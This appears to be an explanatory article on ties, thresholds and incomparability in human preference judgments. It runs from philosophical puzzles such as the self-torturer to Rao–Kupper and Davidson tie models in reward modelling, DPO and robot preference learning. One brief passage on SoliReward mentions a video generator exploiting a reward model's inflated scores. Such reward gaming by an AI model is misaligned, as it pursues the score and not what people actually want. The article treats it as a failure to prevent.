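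Other philosophers think "better" is vague, like "bald". Just as a man can be a borderline case of baldness, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Chang rejects this explanation and concludes that such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On all of these views, a small improvement can leave the tie unbroken, so the test can't decide between them. Some philosophers reject incomparability altogether. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* proves that insensitivity to small improvements, together with four other assumptions, rules out incomparability between the lives a person might lead.

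### Incomparable answers in preference data

Developers often give annotators no way to say that two answers are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises forcing annotators to choose and concludes that the current procedure for aligning AI with human values is "flawed from the start". A tie button only partly solves the problem, because it gives incomparable answers the same label as equal ones.

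*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A person who books Lisbon may have preferred it all along, may have found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have thought it over until they formed a preference. The booking is the same in all three cases, so an AI system trained on it can't distinguish them. A model's uncertainty is also ambiguous, since a 50/50 prediction is compatible with equality, ignorance and incomparability.

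One remedy is to offer "incomparable" as a separate answer from "equal". Wang doubts this would work on a large scale, because people would have to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and indifference, which takes careful conceptual work. A small group of trained experts might manage it but wouldn't represent the wider public.

The small-improvement test avoids part of this problem. Annotators don't need to understand the word "incomparable" because they only compare pairs of answers, and the developer looks for the pattern in their choices. The test still can't distinguish incomparability from noisy judgment, and it needs several comparisons where an ordinary dataset has one. In the 56% example, it would take about 600 independent judgments to show that the annotator's forced choices differed from coin flips.

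Wang also sketches an AI system that could recognise incomparable options. It contains several reward models that weigh the same considerations slightly differently, like members of a jury. If they all favour one option, the system prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose the two replies about the dog have these scores out of 10:

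| Reply | Comfort | Usefulness | Score with 60% weight on comfort | Score with 40% weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Practical | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Consoling, improved | 7 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The two reward models give different results for the original replies, and the results still differ after the improvement. They match only once the consoling reply scores more than 8 for comfort.

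The last two columns could also describe two annotators with firm and opposite preferences. Their votes would split evenly before and after the improvement, so a tie in their pooled votes can pass the small-improvement test even when neither of them finds the replies incomparable. A developer therefore has to have the same person make all the comparisons.

### From "I can't tell" to "neither is better"

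When someone really can't tell two options apart, it is tempting to conclude that the options are equally good for that person. A series of such options turns this into a paradox:

1. If I can't tell x from y, neither is better for me, so they are equally good for me.
2. If x is as good as y, and y is as good as z, then x is as good as z.
3. There are series in which I can't tell any option from the next, although the first and last plainly differ.
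4. Therefore the first and last options in such a series are equally good for me.

Luce's 401 cups of coffee are a series of this kind, and the drinker prefers the first cup to the last. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, describes the example as a sorites paradox about preference. In the original paradox, removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Since the conclusion about the coffee is false, at least one premise must be false. In a semiorder, the first premise is false because tied cups can differ in utility.

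### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Warren Quinn, 1994) gives an example with higher stakes. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference in comfort between neighbouring ones. Each week he may compare the settings freely, then either stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never move back down. Each step seems to give him $10,000 without making him feel worse, but by setting 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give up the $10 million to return to 0.

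Quinn accepted that the man's preferences go round in a circle, and thought them natural in his situation. He proposed that the man choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, instead reject Quinn's description of the device. Suppose the self-torturer, whom they call Alice, repeatedly records how each setting feels, using levels such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain". The same setting may feel different on different occasions, so each setting has a probability of being recorded at each level. If these probabilities were the same for every pair of neighbouring settings, they would be the same at 0 and 1,000. They are not, so the probabilities must change at some step.

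In their example, Alice has an 18% chance of slight discomfort at any given moment at setting 10, and a 19% chance at setting 11. She has to decide whether $10,000 is worth the extra percentage point. If every later step also added one percentage point, another 81 steps would make the discomfort constant.

Voorhoeve and Binmore conclude that however small the change in current, people will sometimes detect it somewhere in such a series. This doesn't require perfect senses. If the voltage rises in tiny steps, even a meter that displays only whole kilovolts changes from 0 to 1 at one of them. But Voorhoeve and Binmore allow that two neighbouring settings might feel exactly alike when Alice compares them only with each other, because what she feels may depend on the setting she has just left.

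Their argument shows that "can't tell" is ambiguous. If it means that Alice can't reliably tell two settings apart in one comparison, the third premise is plausible but the first is not, because one setting may still hurt more often. If it means that the two settings produce the same feelings with the same probabilities, the first premise is plausible but the third fails. The paradox seems convincing when we use one meaning for the first premise and the other for the third.

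In another version of the puzzle, each step hurts slightly more, but $10,000 easily outweighs the added pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare Alice to the employer in Tversky's example who ignores small differences in intelligence. Alice ignores a small difference in pain at every step, but she can't ignore the total increase. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person who saw where these choices lead would revise some of the step-by-step preferences.

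### Imperceptible harms

Derek Parfit applied the problem to harm done to other people. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button once, and each press slightly increases the current to all of a thousand victims. No victim can feel a single press, but after a thousand presses all of them are in severe pain. If an unnoticed change can't make anyone worse off, no torturer has harmed anybody.

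Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers acts wrongly. One could avoid this conclusion by blaming each torturer for taking part in something that collectively causes great suffering. Parfit tested this explanation with a lone torturer who presses the button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He believed that this torturer also acts wrongly, despite acting alone. He therefore preferred to reject the first premise and hold that a pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, because the victim can mind it slightly more without realising it.

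Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that supposedly imperceptible effects are better treated as probabilities of harm. If each press gave every victim a one in 1,000 chance of noticeably worse pain, a torturer with a thousand victims should expect each press to hurt one of them noticeably. But if a press changed nobody's chance of feeling worse, the expected harm would be zero, and we would still have to ask whether unfelt harm counts.

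### Goodman's third item

A third item can reveal a difference between two that look alike. Kistler (2011) describes three coloured surfaces that show the semiorder pattern: A looks the same as B, and B the same as C, but C looks different from A. Nelson Goodman had drawn a general rule from such cases in 1951, that two colours count as the same appearance only if they match exactly the same other colours.

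Delia Graff Fara challenged this view in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001). She argued that if two things look the same, the way they look is the same, so if one looks red, the other does too. Looking the same must then be transitive, and she held that nothing in our experience shows otherwise. In a discussion of hallucination, Farkas (2006) distinguishes between two experiences seeming the same and a person being unable to tell them apart. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing these two ideas. If a person can fail to notice how things look to them, being unable to tell experiences apart could be intransitive even if seeming the same is transitive.

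Goodman's rule may offer a way to find hidden differences in preference data without forcing annotators to choose. Suppose an annotator calls egg answers A and B equal, prefers a third answer C to A, and calls C and B equal. With a fixed threshold, C is more than δ above A but at most δ above B, so B must be better than A. This inference requires all three answers to be about equally easy to compare. The consoling reply, the practical reply and the improved consoling reply produce the same pattern, but in that case the pattern may only mean that the practical reply is hard to rank against anything.

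### Whether unnoticed differences count

In *Quality Precision*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ben (2025) asks what follows if some differences in enjoyment are too small to notice. Ice cream with a quality of 100 clearly tastes better than ice cream with a quality of 80, but it would take hundreds of blind tastings to distinguish 100 from 99. A manufacturer could switch to a cheaper sweetener, then a cheaper preservative, then a vanilla substitute, without customers noticing any single change. Once quality has fallen to 90, a rival selling ice cream of the original quality can attract those customers. Improvements can add up in the same way. Ben once watched a more skilled colleague make five or six changes to a document's layout. Most of them seemed to make no difference, but the final result was strikingly better.

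Ben then poses a dilemma in which either a million people each get an experience worth 100 points, or a million and one people each get one worth 99. The first option gives about a million more points in total, while the second serves one more person, and the others can't notice the point they each lose.

The case for the second option is that enjoyment exists only in the mind. One piece of string can be longer than another even if our ruler is too coarse to show it, but if a person can't tell which experience they enjoy more, it seems odd to insist that they enjoy one more. The case for the first option is that a noticeable difference is made up of many unnoticeable ones. If each step from 100 to 90 left enjoyment unchanged, the whole decline would too, yet customers leave when the rival appears.

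Ben leans towards the first option, partly because of personal experience. Ben has sometimes noticed blurred vision and only then become aware of a painful migraine that had already lasted more than an hour. Looking back, Ben seemed to have been responding to the pain, for example by repeatedly adjusting the screen's brightness. This resembles Peirce and Jastrow's finding that people respond to differences they don't notice. But Ben might have been reacting to blurred vision or tiredness, so these actions don't prove that Ben was already in pain.

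One commenter suggested treating the quality points as chess ratings. An ice cream with a one-point advantage would then win 50.14% of comparisons, so among a million people, about 2,800 more would prefer it than would prefer the other. Ben's description implies a larger effect, since a difference shows up within hundreds of tastings only if people choose the better ice cream roughly 55% to 60% of the time. Another commenter objected that choices are evidence of which option people prefer but give little support for treating enjoyment as a quantity. If that is right, the million extra points in the first option may not measure anything. The decline from 100 to 90 is still a problem, because that objection to it requires only that people prefer the original ice cream.

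The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Someone who thinks only feelings matter can agree with Voorhoeve and Binmore that a small change alters how often a person has a better or worse feeling. These changes in probability add up across people and occasions, even if nobody can detect them in one comparison. The views conflict only over differences that never affect what anyone feels.

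The quality of many chatbot answers doesn't depend on the annotator's feelings. A wrong notice period can cost a tenant money whether or not the annotator spotted it. People's feelings matter more for jokes and voices, as they do for ice cream, so a developer who changes these in small steps could repeat the manufacturer's mistake. If each update lowered a chatbot's reward by 0.05, people would prefer the previous version only 51.2% of the time, which a normal test would miss. After 20 updates the reward gap would be 1, and people would prefer the original 73% of the time. The developer could detect the decline by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

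## Adding a threshold to statistical models of choice

Annotators make mistakes and also report ties, so a model of their answers needs both noise and a threshold. A semiorder has a threshold but no noise, so it can't account for mistakes. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models do account for mistakes, but they don't allow ties. Statisticians began building models with both features around 1960. According to the dissertation *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, judges often could not express a real preference, and analysts either ignored the ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random.

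### A threshold on the felt difference

Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B, whose reward gap is Δ. On any one occasion, the difference they feel is

D = Δ + noise

where the noise follows a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve. The annotator reports a preference only if the felt difference is large enough. They prefer A if D is above the tie threshold δ, prefer B if D is below −δ, and otherwise call the answers equal.

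These models apply the threshold to the felt difference in utility, which includes noise, whereas a semiorder applies it to the true difference. An annotator may therefore tie two answers that are far apart in utility, if noise cancels the gap, or prefer one of two equally good answers.

To prefer A, the annotator needs noise above δ − Δ. The logistic curve gives the probability of this directly, and the same reasoning works for B:

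P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − δ)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ + δ))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = (θ² − 1) × P(A) × P(B), where θ = e^δ

If δ is 0, θ is 1, ties disappear and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is 1, an annotator comparing two equally good answers prefers A 27% of the time, prefers B 27% of the time and reports a tie 46% of the time. When A's reward is higher by 1, the figures are 50%, 12% and 38%. The threshold is thus the reward gap at which an annotator reports the better answer as better half the time.

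P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published this model in 1967. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), they reasoned that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, and called δ a "threshold of sensory perception". Agresti (1992) gives wine-tasters' comparisons of chardonnay brands as an example of the data these models describe.

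Developers can train a reward model with these formulas in the usual way. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, whereas training on a preference pushes them apart. With δ = 1, for example, the penalty for a tie rises from 0.77 when the scores are equal to 0.97 when they differ by 1 and 2.29 when they differ by 3.

### Bell-curve noise, and ties without a threshold

In 1960, before Rao and Kupper, W. A. Glenn and H. A. David added a threshold to Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed noise. Using the normal curve instead of Rao and Kupper's makes little difference to the probabilities. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.7 and δ is again 1, two equally good answers give a 28% chance of preferring A, a 28% chance of preferring B and a 44% chance of a tie. If A is better by 1, the chances are 50%, 12% and 38%.

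In 1977 K. S. Krishnan added a threshold to the logit model, which economists use to predict choices such as how people travel to work. A commuter who cannot tell whether the bus or the train is better still has to take one of them, so the model also needs a rule for what people choose when the difference between the options is below the threshold. Models of preference data need such a rule too when annotators are not allowed to declare a tie.

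Roger Davidson proposed a model without a threshold in 1970. He started from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the ratio of preferences for A to preferences for B should equal the ratio of the two values, e^Δ. For a gap of 1 that ratio is 2.7. The Rao–Kupper model violates the axiom, because 50% against 12% is a ratio of 4.2. Davidson kept the ratio and assumed that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities:

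P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A) × P(B))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.86, equal answers tie 46% of the time, as they do in the Rao–Kupper model with δ = 1. The table compares the two models.

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: A, B, tie | Davidson: A, B, tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27%, 27%, 46% | 27%, 27%, 46% |
| 1 | 50%, 12%, 38% | 41%, 15%, 43% |
| 2 | 73%, 5%, 22% | 57%, 8%, 36% |
| 3 | 88%, 2%, 10% | 70%, 3%, 27% |

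Ties become rarer in both models as the gap grows, but Davidson's derivation does not involve noticing a difference. Finding that annotators mostly tie on close pairs is therefore not yet evidence that they have a threshold.

The choice of model also affects the estimated reward gap. If annotators choose A 50% of the time, choose B 12% of the time and otherwise tie, the Rao–Kupper model gives a gap of 1.00 and Davidson's gives 1.43. Davidson's estimate depends only on the ratio of A choices to B choices, so discarding the ties would not change it. If the Rao–Kupper model is true, discarding the ties would inflate the gap of 1.00 by 43%.

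*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's approach to comparisons of more than two items at once.

### What a ban on ties does to the reward gap

Many preference datasets contain no ties because the annotators had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such data if the annotators really follow the Rao–Kupper model. They assumed that annotators who would have tied instead pick an answer at random. Half the ties then turn into votes for A:

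share choosing A = P(A) + ½ P(tie)

With δ = 1 and a true gap of 1, the share is 50% plus half of 38%, or 69%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 73% for a gap of 1. Fitting it to a share of 69% gives an estimated gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80, and more data will not correct the error.

Liu and colleagues prove this in two steps. They first show that the best possible Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the share of forced choices for each pair. They then set the two expressions for that share equal and solve for the learned gap Δ̂:

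Δ̂ = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the learned gap but never reverses it. Its size cannot exceed log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.43 when δ is 1. Because of this limit, small gaps shrink by the largest proportion. A gap of 0.1 shrinks by 21%, and a gap of 3 by 13%, to 2.61.

The theorem treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so the gaps between scores must be additive. If A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1, the formula gives a gap of 0.80 for each of these pairs and 1.67 for A and C. No scores can satisfy all three, because the first two gaps add up to 1.60. The conflict is small, and it does not arise if each prompt has only two answers.

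### The correction and the experiments

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for data without ties. At each training step, their algorithm treats the model's current gap as shrunken, solves the formula above for the corresponding true gap, and uses the result in the Bradley–Terry penalty.

As printed, the algorithm seems to adjust the gap in the wrong direction. In the example, the average penalty is lowest when the gap inside it is 0.80, because that gap reproduces the 69% share. If the algorithm enlarges the model's gap before computing the penalty, the model has to learn a gap of only 0.64 to reach 0.80. To recover the true gap of 1, the algorithm would have to shrink the model's gap from 1 to 0.80 before computing the penalty.

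For most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than the reference model, a fixed copy of the chatbot from before training.

The first experiment was a simulation with known rewards. The researchers generated verdicts from the Rao–Kupper model, broke the ties at random for the Bradley–Terry fit, and trained the same neural network with each model. The Rao–Kupper version came closer to the true gaps in reward, by an average of 0.021 for θ = 2 and 0.035 for θ = 10, which confirms the theorem under its assumptions.

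They next applied the correction to a public dataset from Anthropic with more than 160,000 comparisons and no ties. A very small language model, with 160 million parameters, predicted the preferred answer in 53.3% of test pairs without the correction. With the correction, accuracy rose to 55.8% for θ = 2, 60.4% for θ = 5 and 59.6% for θ = 10.

This is weak evidence that the correction removes the bias. Shrinkage doesn't change which answer has the higher score, so a perfectly fitted model would have the same accuracy with or without it. The improvement presumably comes from some other effect of the changed penalty on training. The test may also have been small, since all four accuracies are multiples of 1/240. That suggests about 240 test pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points for each accuracy.

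In a test using a larger model (2.8 billion parameters) and θ = 5, two AI judges compared the corrected chatbot's answers with those of an ordinary DPO chatbot. Excluding ties and refusals, the corrected chatbot won 55.8% of Llama's comparisons and 53.7% of Qwen's.

Liu and colleagues wanted data with ties but had no human tie labels, which they acknowledge as their main limitation. Instead, they used Llama and Qwen to judge whether the two answers in each pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. Both models were given the same pairs and the same question, so the fourfold difference comes from the models.

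They then trained chatbots on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version with the Rao–Kupper formulas. The more tied pairs the mixture contained, the more often the Rao–Kupper chatbot won, and its lead was largest when every pair was a tie. But DPO normally starts from an exact copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a gap of zero, where a tie is already as probable as it can be. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the Rao–Kupper chatbot unchanged. Its lead in that case suggests that ordinary DPO made the other chatbot worse by teaching it arbitrary preferences, and does not show that the Rao–Kupper chatbot learned anything.

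The tie counts also conflict with θ = 5, the value used in these experiments, at which equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis with ten reward models that measured a gap between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs in this dataset. Even if we use their formula to undo the shrinkage, each of those pairs would have at least a 9% chance of a tie. That implies more than 12,000 ties, several times as many as either labelling model produced.

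### How developers have used the tie models since

At about the same time, Chen and colleagues built both the Rao–Kupper and the Davidson model into DPO. For one translation task, they had a language model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results automatically. They used the best and worst translations of each sentence as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They set θ = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model, so that equal items would tie half the time.

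Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. With either tie model, quality was about as good as with ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, and the chatbot stayed closer to the reference model. At their best setting, the tie models also classified new pairs as clear or tied with 73% to 74% accuracy. The model with a threshold and the one without did about equally well, so these experiments support modelling ties but do not favour a threshold.

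In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) also built the Rao–Kupper threshold into DPO. They counted two answers as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. For example, two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, although the original dataset records a preference for one of them. Their method predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO, even when the training data contained no ties. Without ties, the threshold only requires a larger gap before the penalty becomes small, so this part of the improvement cannot come from information in ties.

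*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced tie labels from people, using 182,000 comparisons of videos to train a reward model. When the test included ties, the Rao–Kupper model raised accuracy over Bradley–Terry from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion. With ties excluded, it was about one percentage point less accurate on both, so its advantage came from predicting which videos people would call equal, not which one they would prefer.

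They fixed θ at 5 instead of estimating it, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a later system for generating videos, also uses 5. Neither value is a measurement of the smallest difference people can notice.

Other developers count a tie as half a win for each side. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, do this for pairs in which both videos passed a quality check. On average, this has the same effect on the penalty as breaking ties at random, so it shrinks gaps as Liu, Ge and Zhu describe. Lian and colleagues want this shrinkage because it keeps the reward model from giving a few acceptable videos very high scores, which a video generator could exploit. They don't treat two failed videos as tied, because one may be much worse than the other.

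*EditReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for edited images, uses nearly the same calculation for a different reason. The paper argues that an overall tie often hides opposite strengths, such as one image following the instructions better while the other looks better. It therefore turns each such tie into two records, one with each image as the winner. For a model with a single score per image, this is equivalent to the half-win rule with twice the weight on each tie.

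In some settings, the treatment of ties hardly matters. *RENEW* (2026) trains models that predict what will happen in simple puzzle games. A computer picks the more accurate of two predictions and reports a tie only if their errors are identical, so no threshold is involved. Whether these ties were counted as half-wins or left out made a small and inconsistent difference.

### Random guesses and informative guesses

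Liu, Ge and Zhu's result depends on their assumption that annotators guess at random when they would rather have tied. The same model also covers annotators who don't guess at random, though the paper does not work out that case. An annotator who ties has felt a difference D between −δ and δ, which is almost never exactly zero. If they have to choose, they can follow its sign, picking A if D is positive and B if it is negative.

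They then choose A in two cases: when they would have reported a preference for A anyway, and when they would have tied while leaning towards A. Adding the probabilities gives

P(D > δ) + P(0 < D ≤ δ) = P(D > 0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The threshold has dropped out, leaving exactly the Bradley–Terry model, so an ordinary fit now recovers a gap of 1 as 1 whatever the value of δ. The shrinkage comes from random guessing, not from the threshold alone.

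Annotators might also guess at random on some pairs and follow their impression on others, or they might read both answers again and go by the new impression, even if it is weak. The table shows the results for a true gap of 1 with δ = 1, assuming that the noise in the second reading is independent of the noise in the first.

| When the annotator would have tied, they | Share choosing A | Gap learned by Bradley–Terry |
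|---|---|---|
| guess at random | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| guess half the time, follow the sign of D otherwise | 71.1% | 0.90 |
| follow the sign of D | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| read again and follow the new impression | 77.8% | 1.26 |

Banning ties can therefore shrink the gap, leave it unchanged or enlarge it. In perception experiments, guesses are probably informative, since Peirce and Jastrow did better than chance even when they reported no confidence. Annotators of chatbot answers may behave differently, particularly if they are paid per pair.

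A developer can check whether annotators guess at random or follow the sign of D by letting them declare a tie and then asking them to choose anyway. In the example, 50% of these extra choices would favour A if annotators guessed, compared with 61% if they followed the sign of D. About 170 choices would usually be enough to tell the two apart if we already knew that A was better. With chatbot answers, we would have to infer which one was better from other annotators' votes, so the test would need more data.

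The benefit of a tie option also depends on how annotators guess when forced to choose. For two nearly equal answers, with δ = 1 and already known, 100 judgments that allow ties estimate the gap between them as precisely as 115 forced choices by annotators who follow the sign of D, or 186 by annotators who guess at random when they would otherwise report a tie. Allowing ties helps even when forced choices are unbiased, because a tie also shows that the felt difference was small.

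### What the data can and cannot identify

Forced choices alone give almost no information about the threshold. If annotators always follow the sign of D, their choices do not depend on δ. If they guess at random when D is within the threshold, a 69% share for A could come from a gap of 0.80 with no threshold, a gap of 1.00 with δ = 1, or a gap of 1.33 with θ = 5. Liu, Ge and Zhu's correction therefore needs a value of θ from another source.

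Records of ties help to test the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, but data from one pair of answers are not enough. The shares for A, B and a tie add up to 100%, so only two of them are independent, and each model has two parameters. Either model can therefore fit any such result exactly. To test them, a researcher has to assume that many pairs share the same δ or ν and check whether one value fits them all.

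Pairs in which annotators strongly prefer one answer are the most useful for telling the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models apart. Suppose annotators call two equally good answers a tie 46% of the time. If they choose A over B 4.2 times as often as B over A, Rao–Kupper predicts 38% ties and Davidson 40%, which would be hard to distinguish. If they choose A 49 times as often, the predictions are 10% and 19%.

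Even then, the data give the threshold only relative to the noise, which is also the unit of the reward gap. Suppose one annotator has a threshold of 2 and ordinary noise, while another has a threshold of 1 and half as much noise. Both tie on 76% of equally good pairs, the first because they are cautious and the second because they are precise. A pair with a gap of 1 separates them:

| Annotator | Prefers A | Prefers B | Tie |
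|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 27% | 5% | 68% |
| Precise | 50% | 2% | 48% |

But this comparison assumes that the gap is the same for both people. The second row would not change if the precise annotator instead cared twice as much about the difference between the answers and had a threshold of 2 and ordinary noise.

The threshold may also vary between people. Suppose half the annotators never tie and the other half have a threshold of 2. Together they tie on 38% of equal pairs and on 13% of pairs with a gap of 3. If both models are set to match the 38%, a single-threshold model predicts only 8% ties at a gap of 3, while Davidson's model predicts 21%. A researcher who pooled these answers could mistake a mixture of thresholds for evidence against thresholds. A researcher can estimate a separate δ for each annotator from many judgments, but not from a single one.

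The threshold may vary between prompts. For example, annotators may need a larger difference in quality to report a preference between two tax explanations than between two jokes. If so, a reward model trained with one δ for all prompts will underestimate the difference in quality between the tax explanations. When each prompt has only one pair of answers, a high share of ties could mean either a small difference in quality or a high threshold, and only an assumption can separate the two.

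### Graded answers

Some developers ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. The felt-difference model handles this by adding more thresholds. Suppose an annotator says "slightly better" when D is between 1 and 2, "better" between 2 and 3, and "much better" above 3, with the same cut-offs in the other direction. For a gap of 1, the model predicts these answers:

| Verdict on A | Probability |
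|---|---|
| Much better | 12% |
| Better | 15% |
| Slightly better | 23% |
| About equal | 38% |
| Slightly worse | 7% |
| Worse | 3% |
| Much worse | 2% |

The first three rows add up to the 50% who preferred A in the Rao–Kupper model, the special case with one threshold on each side. The idea is old in statistics. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) had already extended the Bradley–Terry model to ordered strengths of preference, with ties as a special case.

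*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to reward models and estimates the thresholds from the data along with the scores. Earlier methods required developers to choose such numbers by hand. For example, Meta experimented with requiring an additional score gap in Llama 2 of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better".

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the reward model places every training pair between the correct thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the training loss. No finite set of scores and thresholds is then the best fit. They prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared thresholds, so the fitted values depend partly on how strong a penalty the developer chooses. A fitted threshold of 0.5 in one model and 1 in another therefore need not mean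 that the first model's annotators noticed smaller differences.

They trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven grades, from −3 to +3. They then compared their method with three of the hand-tuned methods on two benchmarks. The version with equal thresholds in both directions had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On 448 test pairs from one dataset, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Adding thresholds to a reward model after training gave at most 16.1% for exact grades and 48.7% within one grade, so the grades seem to help most when they shape the scores during training.

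In another test, a Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors and the graded model made 282. When the models were wrong, the Bradley–Terry model scored the worse answer 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the graded model. Some of this smaller gap may reflect a smaller scale, since a penalty that keeps the thresholds small also discourages large gaps between scores.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried a version in which the thresholds could differ between the two directions, but the version with equal thresholds usually performed better. They suggest that biases such as loss aversion might make the thresholds differ. A preference for one position on the screen would produce the same pattern of answers. An annotator who reports that A is better when D is above 1.2 and that B is better when D is below −0.8 gives the same answers as someone with a threshold of 1 in both directions and a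 bias of 0.2 towards B.

Like a tie, the middle grade still covers different states of mind. Afsharrad and colleagues define it as finding the answers about equal or being unsure which is better.

The thresholds also depend on how annotators use the labels. To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one grade. Even when they shifted every label, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels, because the thresholds moved to compensate. This is useful when one team of annotators says "better" where another says "slightly better". It also means that a fitted boundary between "about equal" and "slightly better" can move without any change in what people can notice.

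## Letting people answer "about equal" when training AI systems

Even if a fitted threshold doesn't measure what people can notice, recording ties may still help a developer train a better AI system. The main argument for a tie button is that without one, annotators who have no preference must make one up. Liu, Ge and Zhu showed that if they guess at random, the reward model learns gaps that are too small. Close decisions are also tiring, and an annotator who has spent two minutes comparing two equivalent answers has less patience for the next pair. A tie is also evidence that the gap is small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in people's votes on chatbots were most common when the two models were closely matched.

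The "about equal" option also has drawbacks. Annotators can choose it to avoid reading carefully. They may also choose it when they have a faint preference, although Peirce and Jastrow found that such faint impressions are right more often than not.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

Some robots learn what their users want by choosing options for them to compare. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally plausible. To halve the range with one answer, the robot asks whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. This question would be ideal if the owner could perceive any difference in speed, however small, but a real owner can't tell these two speeds apart.

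A popular rule called *volume removal* produces questions like this. The robot keeps a set of candidate reward functions, which are guesses about what the person values, and looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidates. Let p be the probability that a person with a particular reward function picks the first option, and p̄ the average of p over all the candidates. For two options, the rule maximises

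1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

The expected volume removed is largest when p̄, the average predicted chance that the person picks the first option, is 50%, whether the person would answer confidently or choose at random. Two identical options always give 50%. Bıyık and colleagues therefore prove that a question with identical options is a global optimum of the rule, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. They conclude that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search tends to stop at other questions before finding this one.

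Their alternative is to maximise the *information gain*,

H(p̄) − average of H(p)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50/50 answer and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the person's own uncertainty. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

Suppose the owner picks the speed closer to their ideal in 53% of comparisons between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, but in 90% of comparisons between 3 and 7 m/s. Both questions divide the range at 5 m/s.

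| Question | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s or 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 m/s or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 0.003 bits |
| 3 m/s or 7 m/s | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

Volume removal ranks the three questions equally, but one answer to the last is worth about 200 answers to the second. The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. If each question takes the person some time or effort, the robot should stop once no remaining question provides enough information to justify that time or effort.

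### What the "about equal" button added

Bıyık and colleagues also gave people a third answer, "About Equal". Their model of when people choose it uses the same formula as Rao and Kupper's, with the "minimum perceivable difference" δ set to 1. They tested it on simulated users with 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into baskets, and moving a robot arm around obstacles.

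Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of users' rewards than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Allowing that answer also helped volume removal, because a pair of identical options was no longer its best question. Users gave fewer wrong answers too, but this would happen even if allowing ties did nothing for learning, because some answers that would have been wrong become ties, as do some that would have been correct.

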